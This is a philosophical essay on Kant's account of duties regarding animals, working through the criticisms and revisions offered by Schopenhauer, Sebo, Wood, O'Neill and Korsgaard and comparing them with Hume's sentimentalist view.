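Kant's best-known example is a dog that has served its master long and faithfully and is now too old to work. Kant says the master ought to look after it until it dies. He calls the dog's service an analogue of merit, and thinks that rewarding it makes us more ready to reward people who have served us. If the master has the dog shot because it is no longer useful, he breaks no duty to the dog, which "cannot judge", but he damages the kind and humane qualities in himself that he ought to show to other people.

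Kant refers here to *The Four Stages of Cruelty*, William Hogarth's 1751 series of engravings. A child torments a dog or a cat, then as a grown man runs over a child with his cart, and finally commits murder. Kant also mentions that in England butchers and doctors did not sit on juries, because the sight of death had hardened them.

On this basis, Kant holds that we may kill animals only quickly and painlessly, and never for sport. We may make them work, but we mustn't strain them, and we should give them only the kind of work we have to do ourselves. He condemns painful experiments done merely for speculation when we could reach the same end without them. He had been more lenient in his lectures, where he said that experimenters act cruelly but for a praiseworthy purpose. He thinks we should be grateful to an old horse or dog as if it were a member of the household, and he noted with approval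 that Athens punished people who let an aged workhorse starve. He also liked to tell his students that Leibniz, after studying a tiny worm, put it back on its tree with its leaf.

A farmer who followed all these rules would treat his animals well. The dispute is about why he should.

### What the dog has to do with it

Kant's explanation outraged Schopenhauer. He complained that, on this view, we should pity animals only to practice sympathy for human beings, as if animals were training dummies.

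Suppose a man is dying alone on an island with his dog, and he spends his last hour burning it with a hot iron. He won't live to be cruel to anyone else, but Kant can still say he acts wrongly, because he violates a duty to himself. That verdict is right, but it locates the wrong in what the man does to himself. If someone asked us what was so bad about his last hour, we would talk about what he did to the dog.

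Baranzke thinks this objection misreads Kant. In the lectures, Kant based our duties about animals on our duties to mankind, but he later put them in *The Metaphysics of Morals* among the perfect duties to oneself, the strict ones that he thought fundamental to all morality. Baranzke argues that if Kant had wanted only to protect other people, he would have listed these duties under duties to others. On her reading, a moral being can bind itself to take responsibility for creatures that can't bind it in return, much as we take responsibility for our own bodies.

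Kant took the duty seriously, as its place in his book shows, but the reason he gives there is that cruelty dulls our sympathy with animals and so weakens a disposition "very serviceable to morality" in our dealings with other people. Baranzke's idea of responsibility doesn't provide a reason based on the animal itself either, since I can also bind myself to look after a vintage car. To explain why neglecting a dog is worse, we have to mention that the dog suffers.

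A blog post, *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), makes a better case for Kant. It argues that treating a dog's loyalty as worthless casts doubt on how much we value loyalty in people. It adds that anyone with a duty also has some duty to prepare for it, and that damaging one's own humanity is serious. All of this seems true. But we pension off an old servant because of what she did for us, not as practice for being grateful to the next one. If the dog's service is so much like hers, it is strange that our reason for rewarding the dog should be so different.

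### Whether cruelty spreads

Kant's explanation also depends on the psychological claim that cruelty to animals makes people more likely to be cruel to each other, and Hogarth's engravings are not evidence for it. Some people are surely cruel to both animals and people, but the same callousness may cause both. Others may shoot old dogs without a thought and be kind to everyone they meet. Baranzke concedes that if someone proved that cruelty to animals had no effect on how we treat human beings, this argument would give us no reason to avoid such cruelty.

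Kant's remark about juries raises another problem for his view. If doctors become hardened, they do so by helping people, so an act can't be wrong merely because it hardens the person who does it. Kant could say that a doctor has a good reason to run the risk, while a man who torments a dog has none. But then cutting up lifelike dolls for fun would be just as wrong as tormenting the dog, if it dulled one's sympathy as much. Most people would find cutting up the dolls creepy, but would call only the torment wicked.

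Kant's main reason for not hurting dogs is that cruelty to them dulls our sympathy for other people. That reason wouldn't apply to the visitor from another planet, which has no sympathy, though Kant's moral law binds it as it binds us. The visitor could pull a dog apart to see how it worked and still keep every promise it had made to us, with no harm to its character.

Although Kant refused to base morality on human feeling, he made the protection of animals depend on it, in one way more than Hume did. If I feel nothing for fish, cruelty to them can't weaken my sympathy for them. Hume can at least say that I would feel more from the general point of view, and blame me for my indifference.

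### What happens to human bodies

Sebo argues that Kant's position also casts doubt on the moral standing of human beings. He grants for the sake of argument that no animal is rational. If rational nature is the only end in itself, he says, our direct duties concern only rational nature. But human beings also have bodies and appetites, which belong to the natural world as a dog's do. These would matter only as far as rational nature depended on them.

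If our direct duties protected only people's ability to reason, the results would be strange. We would have a direct duty not to cut off someone's head, because they need it to reason. But a person can reason without their left arm, whereas an anaesthetic stops them reasoning for a while. Sebo concludes that we would have a direct duty not to anaesthetise patients before surgery, but only an indirect duty not to amputate their limbs against their will.

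Kantians can answer by pointing to the phrase "against their will". The patient agrees to the anaesthetic, whereas the victim doesn't agree to lose an arm. Kant's formula of humanity forbids us to override people's choices by force, whatever part of them we interfere with.

But someone who cut off my hair while I slept would also be acting without my consent, and taking my arm would be far worse. A Kantian can explain part of the difference by saying that I need the arm for many more of my plans. That doesn't explain why pain is bad. If a torturer hurts me for a minute and leaves no injury, the only plan of mine he upsets may be my wish not to be hurt, which has nothing to do with reasoning. Sebo concludes that reason may be the *source* of the duty not to hurt people without being its *object*. Reason requires us to respect the wish not to be hurt, and dogs have that wish too.

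Sebo's last step needs more argument. When a friend asks me to water her plants, I should do it because she wants it, and I owe nothing to the plants. Perhaps I should likewise respect your wish not to be hurt only because it is the wish of a rational being. To include dogs, Sebo has to show that such a wish matters whoever has it.

He tries to do this with the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman's argument about helping others. Like Kant, Herman bases the duty to help on our own need for help, so it wouldn't bind angels who needed nothing. Sebo infers that vulnerable angels would have to help us even if we could do nothing for them, and that we are in the same position toward animals, though Herman doesn't extend the duty to them. Sebo accepts that purely rational beings, who have no needs, wouldn't have to regard animals as ends, so the visitor would again be free to take the dog apart.

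### Respecting fragments of reason

In their paired papers, *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature* (1998), Wood and O'Neill both reject the idea that a Kantian must see animals as mere things for our use. Wood criticises Kant's argument about animals but keeps most of his conclusions, and still treats rational nature as the one fundamental value.

Kant's formula tells us to treat humanity as an end "in the person" of anyone who has it. Garthoff explains in *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect* that Wood would drop these words because they limit respect for reason to beings who fully possess it. Dogs aren't persons, but they have desires and preferences, and they are frustrated when they don't get what they want. Wood regards these capacities as recognisable fragments of rational nature and as part of the "infrastructure" it rests on. He thinks that treating them with contempt shows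 contempt for reason itself. His proposal would also help Ruth, who has never been able to reason but has many of these capacities.

Garthoff objects that valuing something doesn't require us to value its parts wherever we find them. Someone who values interstate highways because they make travel efficient must value their bridges, but needn't value a bridge that no road reaches. Similarly, we may have to value desire in beings who use it in reasoning, but it isn't clear why we should value it in a dog.

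Wood's appeal to contempt is a partial answer. A musician might hate to see someone smash a violin that had no strings, even though nobody could play it. But on this view the dog's pain matters because of its connection to the ability to reason, which is peculiar. When a dog catches its paw in a trap, the pain seems bad because of how much it hurts. We wouldn't think it any less bad if we learnt that pain had nothing to do with the ability to reason.

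### Who has obligations and whom they concern

Onora O'Neill starts from the premise that only rational beings can *have* obligations. In *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism*, O'Neill (1997) says that all ethical reasoning is centred on human beings in the limited sense that it is addressed to agents. Animals can still benefit from it, just as a park sign against feeding the bears is addressed to visitors but may be there to protect the bears. She thinks that reasoning from obligations can give us quite strong, though incomplete, reasons to protect individual animals.

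This removes one bad argument, that animals can't have any place in morality because they can't have duties. It also leaves critics with less to object to in Kant, who draws the line at reason rather than species. Wilson (2023), who defends Kant against the charge of speciesism, similarly says that the moral law doesn't permit human beings to be callous.

But O'Neill doesn't think Kant's argument for the unconditional value of rational beings extends easily to animals. In her 1998 paper, she says that Kant's indirect duties support welfare for animals but not rights, and that we can have similar duties regarding species and habitats. So we can have a duty regarding the bears without owing it to them. The park keeper who lets them starve has failed at his job, but O'Neill's distinction leaves open whether he has also wronged the bears.

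### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard uses Kant's own account of value to argue that we owe duties to animals. She begins with an ambiguity in the phrase "end in itself", which can mean a being that can take part in making moral laws or a being with claims that those laws must recognise. Kant thinks only rational beings are ends in either sense. But laws often protect people who couldn't have made them. Our laws against theft and murder protect foreigners, and if only men could vote, they could still pass a law giving women freedom of speech, which a woman could then hold a man to. So even if animals can't make moral laws, rational beings may have to make laws that protect them.

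Kant's test of universal law doesn't tell us what people owe to animals. A false promise fails the test because promises would stop working if everybody broke them. Hunting and eating animals don't depend on a practice like promising, so they would still work if everybody did them. Korsgaard imagines an experimenter who lures a former pet to the laboratory table by calling "kitty" and offering it a treat. Even this trick might pass the test, since cats would probably keep responding to it if everybody used it. She considers this a fault in the test, which also has trouble ruling out plain violence against human beings.

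She turns instead to her argument about what we value when we choose an end. Her new version goes roughly like this:

1. I want food, warmth, company and freedom from pain because of the kind of creature I am. These things have no value apart from someone's interest in them.
2. When I decide that they are worth pursuing, and expect others to help me get them or at least not to stop me, I treat my own good as something that matters.
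3. Much of this good belongs to me as an animal and not as a being that reasons.
4. So what I treat as mattering is the good of a creature for whom things can go well or badly.
5. Other animals are creatures of this kind.
6. So I am committed to treating their good as mattering too.

The fourth step needs a particular idea of what is good for something. Rust is bad for a car only because we want to drive it. Drought is bad for a plant in a fuller sense, since it keeps itself going and doesn't exist to serve us. An animal also *experiences* what is good or bad for it and acts accordingly. Korsgaard says that it matters to itself. She doesn't mean that it is selfish or has a theory about its own importance. A fox that gnaws at a trap is already trying to get something it wants and escape something that hurts.

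Someone may object that we are required to value only the animal nature of *rational* beings. Korsgaard replies with a test that Allan Gibbard suggested to her, based on an idea of R. M. Hare's. If you were about to lose your reason forever, and could decide now whether anyone would torture you afterwards, could you honestly say that the torture wouldn't matter because you would no longer be rational?

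Hardly anyone could. The test shows that interference with our reasoning is not our only objection to torture. But I might care about that future creature simply because it will be *me*. Korsgaard answers that if I claimed my good mattered only because it was mine, I would give nobody else a reason to respect it, and the same argument would rule out duties to people too. This is a fair reply to Kantians, who want duties to people, but it doesn't work against a consistent egoist, who never claimed that his good gave anyone else a reason.

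### From the lecture to the book

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard puts more weight on what is good for us before we choose it. Suppose I have toothache and wonder whether to take an aspirin. If my choice alone made relief good, I would have no reason to choose it. Relief seems to be worth having already because of what toothache is like. Korsgaard argues that as rational beings we need to think that some ends are good absolutely, not just good for someone. We have no special insight into a realm of values, so we start from what is good for us and treat that as good absolutely. Since things can also be good or bad for other animals, we have no reason to leave them out.

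This improves on the version in which choice confers value. It also explains why it seemed odd to say that a person's pain matters only because he is rational.

The main criticism is that Korsgaard has shown what we *can* and usually do value, but not what we *must* value to act rationally. An orthodox Kantian could say that he wants food, rest and freedom from pain because he couldn't reason well without them. He needn't see any value in pleasures that don't help him reason. Responding to the lecture, Garthoff similarly points out that Stoic, Buddhist, Christian and other traditions of self-denial rank the pleasures of the senses far below the goods of reason, and that someone raised in such a tradition might see no value in pleasure at all.

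Korsgaard can say that a person who claims not to value his animal nature is being arbitrary, since he eats when he is hungry and takes his hand out of the fire. Most people who say that pain doesn't matter also care about their own pain. But Kant's argument was supposed to show that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to respecting rational beings. If a strange and joyless person can act for reasons without valuing his animal nature, his choices don't commit him to respecting a dog's.

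### What Hume offers the dog

Hume needs no argument of this kind. When we see the fox in the trap, its pain distresses us, and we disapprove of the man who set the trap and left it unchecked. Nor does Hume have to explain the old dog's claim by likening it to a servant's. Korsgaard remarks that his theory can allow animals some admirable qualities, since these don't require moral thought. If the dog really was loyal and affectionate, we can admire it for that and think its master hard-hearted for having it shot.

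Hume's account gives animals limited protection. He thinks they are too weak to have any claim of justice against us, so they have to rely on our humanity, and our sympathy varies. People who would be horrified to see someone kick a spaniel may give little thought to a shed full of pigs that they never visit. Taking what Hume calls the general point of view can correct their judgment without changing what they do.

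Korsgaard thinks we owe animals more than this. In the lecture she says that people in rich countries don't need to eat animals, and that the benefits of a cruel experiment are not enough to show that we have to perform it. In *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers*, Korsgaard (2018) argues that animals have natural rights, which they hold in the first instance against humanity as a whole. Such a right would not lapse because one farmer felt nothing for his pigs. People would still have to enforce it, as Hume would point out, but they can be obliged to respect it even when they don't.

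Korsgaard doesn't give animals every right that people have. She thinks we may never own a person, but we may own a cat if we treat it in a way that is consistent with its good, because a cat has no autonomy for ownership to violate. She also allows us to neuter it if we give it other things it enjoys, but she doesn't allow us to kill animals for food. It isn't obvious why neutering an animal that otherwise lives well is consistent with its good if ending its good life early is not.

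### Feeling as the ground of protection

If Korsgaard is right, an animal's claim on us rests on its capacity to experience things as good or bad. The moral law still comes from reason, since only a rational being can make the animal's good something that others must respect. But whether the law covers an animal depends on whether it can feel, and on this question Korsgaard is closer to Hume than to Kant.

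Korsgaard's remarks about plants confirm this. Plants also keep themselves going, and she admits that she is tempted to think we may owe something even to them. A drooping plant seems to give us a reason to water it. But in her argument, the dog differs from the plant in that it can *feel* thirsty.

It is less clear how large a role reason still has. In the lecture, Korsgaard holds that nothing has a claim on anyone until a rational being makes a law. So when a dinosaur lay dying of a broken leg, its pain was bad for the dinosaur but not yet the source of any claim. Perhaps that is harmless, since nobody was there to help, but if a rational being had walked past, we would want to say that the pain gave it a reason to help even before it had thought about its own good and drawn the right conclusion. Garthoff takes the simpler view that consciousness is enough to give animals moral standing,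 while reason gives persons a higher standing. This explains the dinosaur case more easily, but it gives up the Kantian hope of deriving all value from reason.

The visitor could also walk past the dog. It has never felt pain, so it can't begin, as Korsgaard does, from the value it places on its own relief. If we object to torture because it hurts, the visitor might accept this as a good objection, and it would then have to admit that the same objection applies to the dog. But it would have learned that pain is bad from beings who feel it, and it could not have learned this by reason alone.

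Korsgaard's view also leaves the visitor's standing uncertain. She says we must value our animal nature as well as our rational nature, which suggests that a being with only a rational nature is still an end in itself. But she ends her lecture by saying that nothing would matter if there were no beings who experience and pursue their own good. The visitor pursues things without experiencing any of them as good. If experience is what makes a being matter, we could wrong the dog but not the visitor, even though only the visitor could tell us we had done wrong.
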